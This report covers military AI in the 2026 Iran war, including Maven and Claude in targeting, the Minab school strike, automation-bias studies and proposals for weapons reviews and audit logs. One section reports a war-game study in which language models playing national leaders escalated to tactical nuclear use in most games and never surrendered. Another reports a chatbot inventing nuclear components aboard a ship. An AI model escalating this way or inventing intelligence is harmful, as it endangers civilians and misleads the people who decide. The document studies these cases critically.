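# Calls for international rules on military AI after the 2026 Iran war

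## The strikes on Iran and the calls that followed

Military AI is the use of artificial intelligence by armed forces, for work ranging from logistics and intelligence analysis to weapons. No treaty deals with it specifically. Governments have discussed it for more than a decade, but they have focused mostly on weapons that pick their own targets. The war that the United States and Israel began against Iran on 28 February 2026 drew attention to another kind of military AI, software that helps officers find targets, rank them and match them with munitions. US forces used such software and struck more than a thousand targets in a day. Analysts in London and New Delhi called for rules in March, and human rights groups followed in June.

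### The war and its numbers

The US called its part of the campaign Operation Epic Fury. General Dan Caine, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, described its opening at a briefing two days later, according to Lopez's report for the Pentagon, *Hegseth says 'Epic Fury' goals in Iran are 'laser-focused'*. He said US Cyber Command and Space Command first disrupted Iranian communications. A single wave of more than 100 aircraft from land and sea followed at 9:45 a.m. Tehran time, along with Tomahawk missiles from Navy ships. Israeli air strikes killed Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, in his compound the same day.

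A two-week ceasefire began on 8 April and a US naval blockade on 13 April (Lopez, 2026, *Hegseth Urges Iran to 'Choose Wisely' During Epic Fury Ceasefire, Blockade*). Fighting resumed in July. The blockade was still in force in early December, when CBS News' *Iran claims more tankers hitting sea mines in Strait of Hormuz* reported that it had redirected 163 commercial vessels.

Writers on the war quote several figures for its pace, but these count different things. The earliest, nearly 900 in the first 12 hours, is for US and Israeli strikes combined. The Institute for the Study of War's *Iran Update Evening Special Report* (2026) attributes it to a single unnamed US official who spoke to Fox News. The official running totals count targets and cover US forces. Strike and target counts cannot be converted into each other, because a large site may take several strikes and planners may list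 one air base as a dozen separate targets.

Caine said that more than 1,000 targets were struck in the first 24 hours. US Central Command (CENTCOM), which runs US operations in the Middle East, gave a figure of more than 5,000 for the first ten days, according to Kurdistan24's *CENTCOM Reports Strikes on Over 5,000 Iranian Targets in First Ten Days* (2026). CENTCOM's commander, Admiral Brad Cooper, gave the better-known figure of 5,500 in a video on 11 March, the twelfth day of the war, as DefenseScoop's *Centcom commander touts use of AI in fight against Iran* (2026) reports. MP-IDSA's *The First AI War*, a commentary from a defence think tank in New Delhi, restates this as 5,500 strikes in ten days and attributes the 900 strikes of the opening hours to the United States alone.

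After 13 days the count stood at about 6,000 targets, according to the *Operation Epic Fury Fact Sheet* (2026) from the U.S. Department of War, formerly the Department of Defense. By 6 April it had passed 13,000, according to CENTCOM's fact sheet of the same title (2026). Caine repeated that number on 8 April for 38 days of combat. Vision of Humanity (2026), a website of the Institute for Economics and Peace, dates it to 9 April, after the ceasefire had begun. The pace fell from roughly 460 targets a day over the first 13 days to about 280 a day between then and 6 April.

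It is hard to say how much of this came from AI. The Washington think tank CSIS, in *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, calls the first day's total a tenfold increase over what was possible before US forces had the software. But Caine said that the opening attack followed months, and in some cases years, of planning against these particular targets, and that hundreds of them were preplanned. A first-day total that large depends heavily on existing target lists and on having enough aircraft and missiles in the region. Fast software ought to matter more for what Caine called dynamic targets, which appear when the aircraft are already in the air. Dynamic targets made up 4,000 of the 13,000, according to the U.S. Department of War's *Epic Fury Quelled for Now, Objectives Accomplished, U.S. Forces Remain Ready* (2026).

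### Maven and Claude

The targeting cycle runs from finding a possible target, through checking and approval, to the strike and the assessment of its effects. Defense One's *What the Claude AI chatbot really does for CENTCOM* (2026) describes the US version, up to the order to strike. A commander asks for options. Intelligence staff build a database of thousands of possible targets, along with "no strike" lists of buildings such as schools. A weaponeer matches targets with available munitions, and a lawyer tells the commander what consequences various strikes would have. Planners then turn the database into a war plan, which operations staff use to write orders for air units.

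The Maven Smart System, Palantir's software for the US military, speeds up several of these steps. It merges intelligence data and helps identify and rank targets. It grew out of Project Maven, which the Pentagon started in 2017 to sort through drone video faster than analysts could watch it. Google, an early partner, left in 2018 after its employees protested, and Palantir took over.

Maven presents its data to users on a map. CENTCOM's version drew on 179 data sources in 2024, CSIS reports, and the number has grown since. Computer-vision models look for possible targets in satellite and drone video and draw a yellow box around each, and human analysts are responsible for checking the labels. A user who selects a detection sees which aircraft or other weapons are nearby and can compare them by distance, fuel and time to strike. The user can then order the strike and watch the result without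 leaving the program. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, said in March that this work used to take eight or nine separate systems, with people moving detections from one to the next by hand.

In exercises that the Army's 18th Airborne Corps held in 2023 and 2024, a targeting cell of about 20 people using Maven matched the performance of the cell of more than 2,000 that served the 2003 invasion of Iraq. An exercise is easier than a war in many ways, so the comparison may overstate Maven's benefit, though CSIS notes that Maven has improved a good deal since.

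Palantir announced in November 2024 that it would bring Claude, Anthropic's large language model, to classified military networks, where it became the language model inside Maven. Accounts of what it did in Iran differ. The Wall Street Journal reported that CENTCOM used Claude for intelligence assessments, target identification and simulated battle scenarios, according to *Claude AI Helped Bomb Iran. But How Exactly?* (Olson, 2026). Three people familiar with Maven told The Washington Post that the system, with Claude embedded in it, was helping with real-time targeting and the ranking of targets, according to a reprint in The News International, *Anthropic's AI tool Claude central to US campaign in Iran* (2026). The Post also reported that the system suggested hundreds of targets and supplied precise coordinates, according to The Decoder's *US military uses Anthropic's Claude for AI-driven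 strike planning in Iran war*.

Defense One describes a smaller role for Claude, as an add-on that does not itself recommend targets but helps Maven's other models work together and makes the system easier to operate. Some of the apparent conflict with the Post's report arises because the Post's sources were describing the combined system, in which older computer-vision models do the detecting. The popular summary that Claude picked the targets goes further than those sources did. However, the Journal's phrase "target identification" refers to Claude itself, which does conflict with Defense One's account. Klare (2026), in *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*, leans towards the larger role. He writes that commanders can use Maven and Claude together to list targets by type, such as radar stations or missile batteries, and rank them by strategic importance. He adds that after an attack,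 the system can review damage reports and produce a new list within minutes.

CENTCOM has confirmed much less. In the 11 March video, Cooper said that US forces were using a variety of advanced AI tools to sift data, but he did not name any product. He said that work that had taken hours or days now took seconds, and added, "Humans will always make final decisions on what to shoot." At a Pentagon briefing on 16 April, he said that people were always "in the loop", according to The Morung Express' *US highlights AI use in Iran operations*. The term means that a person must approve each action before it happens, but it does not specify how long that person looks or at what. *Defence AI Beyond the Headlines*, from the London defence institute RUSI, calls the degree of human oversight in Iran unclear. Nobody has confirmed whether AI had any part in the missile strike on a girls' school in Minab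 on the first day of the war.

Militaries had used such tools before the Iran war. Chatham House's *The Iran war highlights the creeping use of AI in warfare* (2026) points to Ukraine, where a deputy defence minister said that AI analyses more than 50,000 video streams from the front each month, and to reports that Israel used AI to identify potential targets in Gaza. The scale and pace of their use in Iran look new to RUSI.

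### Software that advises and weapons that choose

Maven is a decision-support system, software that analyses data and recommends targets or actions to a person, who decides. Staff use such systems for planning and target selection before any weapon fires, and for assessing the damage afterwards.

An autonomous weapon, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human action. It strikes when its sensor readings fit a general "target profile", according to the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC). The user therefore "does not choose, or even know, the specific target(s)" or the precise time or place of the strike, according to the ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law*. Russia's Lancet attack drone is an example, at least in its upgraded form. It runs object recognition on board, without sending images back to an operator, and can select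 targets by itself from categories that its users set beforehand, according to Vision of Humanity.

US forces also used LUCAS, a cheap one-way attack drone, against Iran. MP-IDSA describes it as capable of autonomous and swarm manoeuvres. As this report uses the term, a drone that steers itself to a target somebody else has chosen is not an autonomous weapon.

Human Rights Watch's *Killer Robots* notes that some autonomous weapons have existed for years, but within narrow limits on where and for how long they operate. Laurent Gisel, who heads the ICRC's arms unit, said in August 2026 that armed forces already use such weapons on the battlefield and in broader settings than before. Al-Monitor (2026) reported that experts still knew of no confirmed case of a fully autonomous weapon directly targeting people.

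SIPRI (2025), the Stockholm peace research institute, compares the two kinds of system and notes that both change what people do in targeting. Commentary on Iran often conflates them. The subtitle of the MP-IDSA piece refers to military autonomy, but its main example is Maven. The difference matters for anyone drafting rules, because a treaty limited to autonomous weapons would not cover Maven so long as a person orders each strike.

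### The law that already applies

International humanitarian law applies to every means and method of warfare, including AI, as the ICRC stresses. Its rules on attacks are set out most fully in Additional Protocol I of 1977 to the Geneva Conventions. The United States, Israel and Iran have not ratified the protocol, but the basic rules bind them as customary law.

The principle of distinction requires attackers to tell combatants and military objectives apart from civilians and civilian objects, and to attack only the former. A school or a house is protected unless the enemy uses it for military purposes. It regains that protection when the military use ends, so a target list can go out of date.

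Under the rule of proportionality, an attack on a lawful target is still illegal if the expected civilian harm would be excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage. Proportionality depends on what the commander could reasonably foresee at the time, not on what the strike turned out to do. No formula converts civilian lives into military advantage, and the commander must weigh one against the other. Software can inform that judgment, as RUSI lists collateral damage estimates among the targeting tasks that AI tools assist or perform.

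The rule of precautions in attack requires attackers to do everything feasible to verify a target and limit harm to civilians. Commanders must choose weapons and timing accordingly, and must call off an attack if it becomes apparent that the target is protected. This rule is the most directly relevant of the three to speed, because checking takes time, and what is "feasible" depends partly on how much time the attacker has allowed.

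### Who called for rules, and when

Three forums come up often in the debate. The Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) is a treaty whose 128 parties decide by consensus. Its expert group on autonomous weapons met in Geneva within days of the first strikes. The First Committee, the UN General Assembly's disarmament committee, decides by majority vote, and its resolutions do not bind states. On 29 October 2026 it adopted a resolution on autonomous weapons for the fourth year in a row, according to the campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots. REAIM (Responsible AI in the Military Domain) is a series of summits that produce voluntary declarations. It had met in A Coruña, Spain, in February, a few weeks before the war.

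The ICRC published a paper on autonomous weapons in March 2026, as part of a campaign for a treaty that began before the war. Calls prompted by the Iran war began the same month. MP-IDSA's commentary cites press reports up to 16 March, so it dates from mid-March or later. Chatham House, the London foreign policy institute, published its piece on 27 March. At about the same time, Vidhi Sharma, who heads work on responsible AI at Future Shift Labs, wrote *Algorithms At War* for Outlook India. It came out on the day of an all-party meeting in New Delhi about the crisis.

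In April, more than 560 Google employees signed an open letter about classified military work. Campaigners appealed to governments in June, the month for which the UN had scheduled a three-day meeting on military AI. Human Rights Watch's *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026), published on 14 June, supported a call by Stop Killer Robots. Amnesty International, Access Now, AlgorithmWatch and many other groups issued a joint statement that month, which CADE's *Rights groups call for halt to AI use in military* reports on. Privacy International also published its own call.

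## How fast targeting reduces human judgment

Most calls for rules rest on the worry that when software produces targets quickly, the people who approve strikes stop judging the targets. Whether that happens depends on what people do at each step of the targeting cycle, what information they have, and how much time they have.

### The targeting cycle, step by step

The cycle begins with finding possible targets. Fixed sites such as bases come mostly from lists that analysts build in peacetime. Mark Cancian, a retired Marine officer at CSIS, said Central Command would have had a longstanding list for Iran, according to The Business Standard's *Bombed Iranian girls' school had vivid website and yearslong online presence*. In *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, Albergotti (2026) writes that the US has compiled its list over decades and that military lawyers scrutinise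 it. AI helps most with unknown or moving targets, which computer vision can pick out of drone video. For fixed sites, language models can scan and summarise the documents on file.

People still have to keep the records current, and they often fall behind. The central US target database, MIDB, dates from the 1980s and relies heavily on manual entry, according to The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, which summarises a Los Angeles Times investigation. Its automated replacement is years late. In the mid-2010s, some target data for Syria were 10 or 20 years old. Software that ranks such records will rank the outdated ones along with the rest. Human Rights Watch warns that the user may be unable to tell which outputs are unreliable.

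Next, somebody has to verify that the site's record is still accurate. The New York Times (2026) reports that the Defense Intelligence Agency supplies much of the underlying data and that officers at Central Command are responsible for checking it. When the data are old, intelligence officers are supposed to update them with imagery from another agency, the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency. Human reviewers look at planned targets again 24 to 48 hours before a strike, according to Albergotti. If they notice something odd, they can ask for a computer-vision check that compares satellite images pixel by pixel. This AI check could catch human mistakes, but under that practice it starts only after a person has become suspicious. A reviewer who sees an old image beside a label that matches it has little reason to ask. US doctrine also includes target vetting, which tests the intelligence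 behind a target, but The Decoder notes that it is optional.

Planners then match the target with a weapon and estimate the harm to civilians. According to Klare, Maven showed which forces were nearby and generated courses of action, including the direction of attack. The Brennan Center, a law and policy institute in New York, says the Pentagon reportedly even used AI to evaluate whether attacks were legal. A weaponeer, a lawyer and a commander can still reject or change what the software proposes, but to do so they need to know what the proposal is based on, and often they cannot find out. The model's output may come without readable reasons, and secrecy rules or a company's trade secrets may hide the data used to produce it. Mistakes from the earlier steps also carry over. If the record describes a school as a barracks, an estimate of civilian harm that relies on the record will leave out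 the pupils, however good the model is.

At the approval step, a commander or a delegate decides whether to attack. The main dangers at this step are lack of time and automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output despite reason to doubt it. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) reports that Steven Feldstein of the Carnegie Endowment calls the time operators have for review "exceedingly small". Feldstein says this makes it harder to ensure meaningful human control. That standard has no agreed definition, but broadly it means that a person has the time, information and authority to make a real decision on force. Jack Shanahan, a retired general and Project Maven's founding director, also sees a risk that people will rely too much on machine outputs and cut short their own review.

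A moving target may have to be found, checked and approved for attack within minutes. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026) describes an early case from the 2019 US raid on the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi in Barisha, Syria. Most US surveillance was focused on Baghdadi's compound, and Maven's computer vision detected a nearby vehicle that human observers had missed. The ground commander called in an attack that killed two men, and a third, Barakat, lost his right arm. Barakat said they were farm labourers driving home from work. The US military rejected his claim of civilian harm and never released the results of a second review. The software had detected a real vehicle, but the people on the ground had very little time to judge whether the men in it were fighters.

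After the strike, staff assess the damage, which is the last chance to learn that a target was wrong. AI can also speed up this assessment and feed the results into the next target list. Larry Lewis, a former US government adviser on reducing civilian harm, thinks this stage carries the biggest risk. He told O'Connor that whether a human or a machine decides matters less than "whether anyone checks the answer afterwards". If a military measures only whether it destroyed the building it aimed at, it will count a hit on a school as a success.

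### How much time a reviewer has

A thousand targets in 24 hours is one every 86 seconds, but reviewers work in parallel, so each can spend longer than that on a target. For example, 50 people working 12 hours each would have 600 hours in total, or 36 minutes per target. If two people had to check each target, each would have 18 minutes.

The time per target depends heavily on staffing and on how many targets have already been vetted. The table shows this time when one person checks each target, first for all 1,000 targets and then assuming staff had properly vetted 800 of them before the war. All figures are illustrative.

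| Reviewers, each working 12 hours | All 1,000 targets still to check | Only 200 still to check |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 36 minutes | 3 hours |
| 20 | 14 minutes | 72 minutes |
| 10 | 7 minutes | 36 minutes |
| 1 | 43 seconds | 3.6 minutes |

The row for 20 people matches the size of the Maven cell in the Army exercises, which did the work of a cell of more than 2,000. If 2,000 people worked 12 hours on 1,000 targets, they would have 24 hours of staff time for each target. The comparison is loose, because most of them would not have been reviewers. But needing fewer staff, the usual argument for the software, also means having fewer people who might notice a mistake. Commanders could use the time saved for extra checks or to strike more targets.

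The last two rows cover the staff whose job is to prevent civilian harm. Central Command's team had shrunk from ten people to one, according to *Pentagon Investigators Say Overreliance on Palantir AI Tech Contributed to U.S. Strike* (Torpey, 2026), which summarises a Bloomberg investigation. Across the whole department, such teams had lost about 90% of their staff, leaving fewer than 20 people.

Prewar vetting helps only if it was thorough and recent. Staff should have had plenty of time to check the hundreds of preplanned targets. But Newswav's *Old intelligence and AI?* cites a Washington Post report that planners added hundreds of new locations to potential target lists in the weeks before the attack. An old target can also be more dangerous than a new one because people assume someone else has checked it.

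The time available to review each building also depends on what counts as a target. In Minab, US weapons hit a school and 12 other structures in the adjoining compound, according to Amnesty International. If planners listed all of these as a single target, 36 minutes for that target would have meant less than three minutes per building.

Nobody outside the US military knows how long reviews actually took. But Bloomberg's sources said the pace of the first day, when the administration wanted an overwhelming opening assault, left less time for additional confirmations. The United States chose that pace, and Human Rights Watch argues that an attacker cannot use time pressure it created as a legal excuse.

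### Experiments on automation bias

*Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, a 2024 paper by Colin Holbrook and colleagues, describes the experiments closest to a targeting decision. Participants saw a rapid series of images marked as enemies or civilians, then saw one of them again without its mark. They had to say whether it showed an enemy or a civilian and decide whether to fire. A robot then gave advice, and they could change their minds. The advice was random, but when it contradicted their choice, participants reversed that choice in more than half of the cases in the first experiment and about two-thirds in the second. Their accuracy fell from roughly 70% to about 50%, the rate expected from guessing.

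Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn ran a much larger experiment for *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, also from 2024. They asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to identify aircraft as friendly or hostile, with advice from either a human analyst or an AI system. People with the least experience of AI were slightly inclined to distrust it. Those who knew a little were the most prone to automation bias, and the effect levelled off among those who knew the most. This suggests that a short introductory course could make officers more prone to automation bias, by giving them confidence in a system without teaching them how it fails.

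Neither experiment tested trained targeting staff, who have more expertise and face legal consequences for mistakes. Holbrook's task was also deliberately hard, which made people unsure of their own answers. But his participants had committed to an answer before they heard the robot's. An officer who starts from a list of recommended targets has not yet formed a view, and may find it harder to disagree.

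People can also err by assuming that nothing is wrong when a machine gives no warning. In *Does automation bias decision-making?* (1999), Linda Skitka and colleagues had students monitor gauges in a simulated flight task, some with an automated aid that usually flagged problems. Students with the aid missed about four in ten of the problems it failed to flag, while students without it missed almost none. The study is old and its subjects were students, but their error resembles what officials later described at Central Command, where some users expected Maven to warn them about stale records.

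### The King's College simulations

People who argue about military AI also often cite a figure of 95%, supposedly the share of war games in which AI models used nuclear weapons. The figure comes from *AI Arms and Influence*, a paper Kenneth Payne of King's College London published in February 2026. Payne had three language models, GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash, play the leaders of rival nuclear powers in a crisis. Each model played six games against each of the others and one against a copy of itself, for a total of 21. On every turn, the models chose from actions ranging from surrender to all-out nuclear war.

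In 95% of the games, at least one side used tactical nuclear weapons, the kind meant for the battlefield. All-out nuclear attacks were rare. No model chose to give in to its opponent, even when losing badly.

The 95% figure is the share of games in which either side used nuclear weapons at least once. Each game ran for many turns, so the figure does not mean that the models chose nuclear weapons 95% of the time. More importantly, no adviser objected to the models' moves and no person had to approve them. The simulations are relevant to whether a government should let a language model advise its leaders in a crisis, but they provide very little evidence about whether a person who receives a targeting recommendation for a particular site will catch a mistake. Holbrook's participants, though inexperienced, are better evidence on that.

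### The school in Minab

The strike that campaigners cite most often hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran, on the first morning of the war. The school taught boys and girls on separate floors, though news reports usually call it a girls' school. Airwars (2026), a group that records civilian casualties, has identified 157 of the dead by name, 123 of them children aged 13 or under. A UN fact-finding mission also reported 157 dead, including 123 children, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). Iranian officials first gave higher figures, up to 175. In April the local prosecutor lowered the official toll from 168 to 156, a count that includes a fetus.

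The school building was once part of the neighbouring Revolutionary Guards navy base. The New York Times established from satellite images that a fence went up between the two sometime from 2013 to 2016. An image from 2018 shows a soccer pitch and playground markings. The school had its own website and appeared on Google Maps. An American analyst spotted the changes in 2019 but recorded them in a tool that was not linked to the official target database. The Decoder reports that people reviewed the building several times after that and nobody updated the database.

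The first findings of the US military's inquiry became public on 11 March. According to people briefed on it, officers at Central Command had created the coordinates from outdated Defense Intelligence Agency data, which labelled the school as a military target. Investigators had considered whether AI models or other data-processing software had caused the mistake, but officials told The New York Times that this was unlikely and that it was probably human error.

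In July, CNN's *US military hasn’t conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike* (2026) reported that the inquiry had sat with a military command for months while leaders held off on ordering a standard review of the intelligence. In September, officials involved in the internal review described three failures to Bloomberg: bad intelligence, outdated imagery and too much trust in Maven. Staff had entered the Minab site into Maven along with other candidates, and Maven recommended it as a target for the first day. Some users expected the system to flag stale records or contradictions, though Torpey notes that it is unclear why. No member of a civilian harm team reviewed the site before the missiles were launched.

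Palantir told Bloomberg that it is not responsible for the underlying data or for spotting gaps in the intelligence, and that there is no evidence its software was at fault. After the strike, the company added features that re-check the intelligence behind a target and flag inconsistencies. A person familiar with the work said these features had already caught some anomalies. Palantir may be right about its contractual duties, but the new features show that such a check was possible.

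The UN mission, which also reported in September, found reasonable grounds to believe that the United States had committed a war crime. It concluded that US forces had not done everything feasible to verify the target and that this "went beyond mere negligence". Amnesty International also found that US forces had failed to take feasible precautions. Both findings concern what US forces had to check, and would apply whether or not they had used AI.

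The US government has not publicly accepted responsibility. President Trump said in March that he believed Iran had hit the school, and later that nobody would ever be able to say what happened. Bloomberg reported in October that senior Pentagon officials planned to hold back the findings until after the midterm elections. The elections were on 3 November, and the findings were still unreleased on 26 November, according to O'Connor.

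AI's part in the strike is therefore reported but not officially confirmed. The most specific claim, that Maven recommended the site, comes from unnamed officials. EconoTimes points out that Bloomberg did not report that software ordered or carried out the attack. The false label was left over from the building's earlier use and did not come from AI. The accounts from March and September mostly cover different parts of the error, though they seem to conflict. A stale record caused the mistake, and according to the later account, trust in Maven is one reason nobody caught it.

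Militaries have made this kind of mistake without AI. In 1999, US forces bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade and killed three people because the CIA had used old maps and mistaken the building for a Yugoslav arms agency. The planners assumed that the CIA had verified the site. In the Minab strike, some staff apparently made a similar assumption about software, on a day when they had a thousand targets to deal with.

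### Could AI make strikes more accurate?

Albergotti argues that AI would probably have saved the school. People missed gradual changes in satellite images and public information about the site, whereas software can compare thousands of images and search the web for every address on a list. Some targeting experts similarly propose automatically checking targets against public services such as Google Maps and sending any anomaly to a human reviewer. This is a good argument for building such checks, but it describes what AI could do. In practice, Maven already had the Minab site in its data and reportedly recommended striking it.

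Old databases can be wrong about real buildings, but AI also introduces errors of its own by inventing information. According to Torpey, an analyst in US special operations used a chatbot that wrongly reported nuclear weapon components aboard a Chinese-flagged ship bound for Iran. The episode came to light in September.

There is little field evidence so far that AI has reduced civilian harm. Shabibi found no sign of a reduction in Somalia, where US forces introduced Maven's algorithms in December 2017. Civilian harm rose after the software arrived. This counts against the assumption that better detection by itself leads to fewer civilian deaths, but it does not prove that the software was responsible, because outsiders cannot tell which strikes it assisted and the campaign may have changed in other ways.

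Other analysts think the debate overstates AI's role in the Iran war. RUSI stresses that algorithms perform separate tasks within a process that people run, rather than turning raw data into finished, approved targets. It considers Minab a human error, probably made worse by cuts to the staff who work on civilian harm, although it thinks AI tools were almost certainly involved somewhere in preparing the strike. Albergotti adds that the Minab compound was a fixed site, and that the military has designed most of its AI for other kinds of targets.

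These are good reasons not to say that AI chose the school, but they are less reassuring about speed. RUSI itself warns that technology may drive human decisions when people and machines work at such different paces, and Albergotti concedes that automation could produce deadly errors at scale. Drawing on his experience, Lewis says that civilian casualties often came from false assumptions that nobody challenged, and that AI which merely copies existing tasks will make this happen faster. He thinks software could also help prevent such deaths, but that militaries don't get features for this because they rarely ask for them.

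## Lifecycle reviews, decision logs and a human veto

Armed forces might ask for such features more often if a rule required them. Vidhi Sharma's article in Outlook India proposes such rules under the name "lifecycle accountability". She wants oversight to continue after a military buys a system and to cover how people train, update and use it. She also wants targeting software to keep logs that let an auditor see how it reached its conclusions, and commanders to have a veto they can really use rather than a symbolic power of approval.

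The article dates from 25 March 2026, less than four weeks into the war. The all-party meeting was held the same day, according to *All parties assure their support for govt measures taken amid West Asia* (2026) from the Indian state broadcaster's News On AIR.

Sharma bases her argument on how AI makes mistakes. In a demonstration known as the "chicken test", a model is shown a picture of a chicken that seems to have three legs because of shadows or an odd camera angle. Some models still answer two, because the chickens in their training data had two legs, and others confidently answer four. A targeting model could likewise mistake a civilian vehicle for a military convoy, and Sharma thinks an analyst who receives hundreds of suggested targets a day can hardly verify each one. She adds that companies' own ethics policies are now the first line of regulation, but she considers them a poor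 substitute for law because a company's priorities shift with political pressure and shareholders' expectations.

The article gives each demand only one sentence. It does not specify which updates should prompt a review, who could read the logs or how much time a commander should get to exercise the veto. The ICRC's April 2025 *Submission to the United Nations Secretary-General on Artificial Intelligence* and several legal studies go into more detail.

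### Article 36 and software that changes

A weapons review is a state's legal check of a new weapon or method of warfare. Sharma attributes the rule on these reviews to "Article 36 of the Geneva Conventions", but it is in Article 36 of Additional Protocol I. The four 1949 Conventions each have an Article 36, but on other subjects.

The difference matters because every state has accepted the Conventions, while the Protocol binds only its 175 parties, which do not include the United States, Israel, Iran or India. The United States signed in 1977 but decided in 1986 not to ratify. According to the ILA American Branch (2016), a group of international lawyers, it was particularly worried that the Protocol would give non-state groups the privileges of regular soldiers. Iran also signed in 1977 but never ratified, and Israel and India never signed. The Wire, an Indian news site, suggests that India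 may object to how far the 1977 protocols expanded the law. Sharma wants India to promote binding norms on lifecycle accountability. India has its own framework for evaluating military AI, but it would be promoting a stricter version of a treaty duty that it has not accepted itself.

Lawyers disagree about whether customary law requires states outside the Protocol to review weapons. Buchan (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Article 36 Legal Review*, cites a 2019 article according to which fewer than 20 countries were known to conduct reviews. The United States conducts them as a matter of policy and says it "does not regard Article 36 as reflecting customary law". Israel praises reviews as the best way to ensure that a state uses only lawful weapons, but does not call them a customary duty. Buchan finds a narrower duty in Article 1 of the Geneva Conventions, under which states must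 "respect" and "ensure respect" for humanitarian law. In his view, this requires a legal check before a new weapon reaches the battlefield. If he is right, all four countries have that duty, and the Conventions themselves require part of what Sharma wanted from them.

Article 36 applies to any new "weapon, means or method of warfare". Buchan defines a means of warfare as equipment that is not itself a weapon but directly affects a force's offensive capability. He includes Israel's Lavender, which marks suspected militants as possible targets, and Gospel, which identifies buildings, even though people make the final decisions. He excludes software for navigation or mapping terrain. By this reasoning Maven would need a review, because it helps rank targets. But the United States reviews only weapons and weapon systems, so it could argue that its policy does not cover Maven. The ICRC takes a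 wider view and says reviews must cover decision-support systems that are part of how forces use a weapon.

Sharma also writes that the rule assumes a weapon stays largely the same after deployment, but this overstates the gap. Buchan reads "new" to include an existing system after a material change, and Britain's defence ministry said in 2016 that any change in a system's use or capability would trigger further review. The ICRC wants a new review whenever a modification alters what a decision-support system does or its effects. Recognising such a change is the harder problem. Changing a few lines of code may matter a great deal or not at all, and a model can become less reliable even when its software stays the same. The table applies these tests to some examples.

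| Change | New legal review? | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Engineers make an AI-enabled drone lighter to save fuel | No | Buchan: no material effect on its function |
| Software that defends a state's own networks gains the ability to attack the enemy's | Yes | Buchan: a material change |
| A tool that summarised intelligence starts ranking targets | Yes | ICRC: a new use |
| Developers retrain a detection model on new images | If tests show altered function or effects | ICRC: a modification |
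| The enemy hides its vehicles differently and the model makes more mistakes | Test again first, and suspend use if it is unreliable | ICRC: results below expectations |
| The state accepts new treaty obligations that affect the system | Yes | Buchan: a change in the law |

Australia plans to review autonomous weapons throughout their service. Buchan thinks the law requires a new review only after a material change. The difference is smaller in practice, because somebody has to test each version to find out whether a change is material.

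Militaries could make this manageable by agreeing limits on updates in advance. The European Union's AI Act does not apply to military systems, but it has a similar procedure for high-risk civilian ones. *Update Opacity* (2026) explains that developers of systems that keep learning can define the permitted updates and the expected changes in performance beforehand. Changes that can affect a system's legal assessment include new data sources, re-labelled data and a move from decision support to automated decisions.

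Developers of targeting software could test every new version on a fixed set of sites whose real use they know. If the results stayed within the approved limits, they could release the version. Otherwise, lawyers would review it again. Developers would need separate results for each type of site, because the overall score could improve even if the software got worse at identifying schools. For example, in a set of 1,000 sites that included 20 schools, a new version could make 5 more mistakes on the schools but 30 fewer on the other sites.

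Changes to what operators see on the screen can matter as much as changes to the model. The ICRC says reviews must take automation bias into account. An update that replaced the date of a satellite image with a single confidence score would therefore warrant a new review, even if the underlying calculations stayed the same.

Some systems also learn in the field, without anyone issuing an update. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) proposes a registry that would record the state of each system's model, and a system could lose its registration after unauthorised learning. *Legal Reviews of War Algorithms*, published by the Geneva Centre for Security Policy (GCSP), draws on the example of cyber weapons, which also evolve, for guidance on when learning tools need another review. *Is US Defense Acquisition Ready to Acquire AI-Enabled Capabilities?* (2026) found that US acquisition policy requires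 plans for software versions and long-term support, but lacks clear triggers for retraining a model, reauthorising it or detecting drift, the loss of accuracy as conditions move away from the training data.

Under Article 36, a state that buys a system must review it itself, whatever the manufacturer or another government says. Chatham House notes that NATO acquired a version of Maven in 2025, so members that are parties to the Protocol would need to do their own reviews before using it for targeting. In *Collaboration without over reliance*, Bruun and Goussac (2026) discuss "lawful by design", which means considering the law from the design stage onwards. They stress that states need to understand what they cannot and should not expect of industry.

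### What a log would record

*Law at the Speed of AI* describes an inquiry into civilian deaths that cannot establish who authorised an attack, under which orders and on what data. To prevent this, a log has to cover people as well as software. It would record the source of each piece of data, when somebody last checked it and who changed it, along with the exact software version, the user's request and the system's recommendation. It would also record what was on the reviewer's screen, how long the reviewer looked at it, what else they consulted and why they accepted or rejected the target. Finally, it would include the order to strike and the later damage assessment.

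Software can record most of this automatically, but the reviewer has to enter the reason, and a tired officer may paste the same phrase into every entry. Records of which images the officer opened, and for how long, are harder to fake. They would also help with the reviews the ICRC wants after each operation, which would examine whether the system's outputs were reliable and how users responded to them.

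An audit is of little use if the people under investigation can edit the log. One common protection is a hash, a short string of characters that a program computes from a file. Changing a single letter in the file produces a different hash. If a unit sends an outside inspector the hash of each log entry when it writes the entry, the inspector can later confirm that nobody changed it, and the unit doesn't have to share the secret contents until then. The inspector cannot tell from the hash whether the entry was true or whether the unit logged everything.

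Sharma does not say who should read the logs, and different readers would need different parts. Before a strike, the commander and the legal adviser need the age and source of the data. Staff who work on preventing civilian harm need to search many entries at once, for example to find labels that nobody has checked in ten years. Investigators need the whole record, which legislators with security clearance could also see. The public could get totals, such as how many recommendations commanders rejected. At least one of these readers has to be outside the chain of command. Otherwise the command that made a mistake can also withhold the findings, as the Pentagon has done over Minab.

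Logs could also affect a commander's legal position, which depends partly on what they could reasonably foresee. Geairon (2026), in *Deciding under algorithms*, argues that decision-support systems change what commanders can foresee in practice, because they shape what commanders can anticipate, compare and justify beforehand. If the log shows that the commander's screen displayed an image's ten-year-old date, the commander can hardly claim not to have known the image was old. But the log would protect a commander who asked for a newer image and was falsely assured that the old one was still accurate.

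### What makes a veto real

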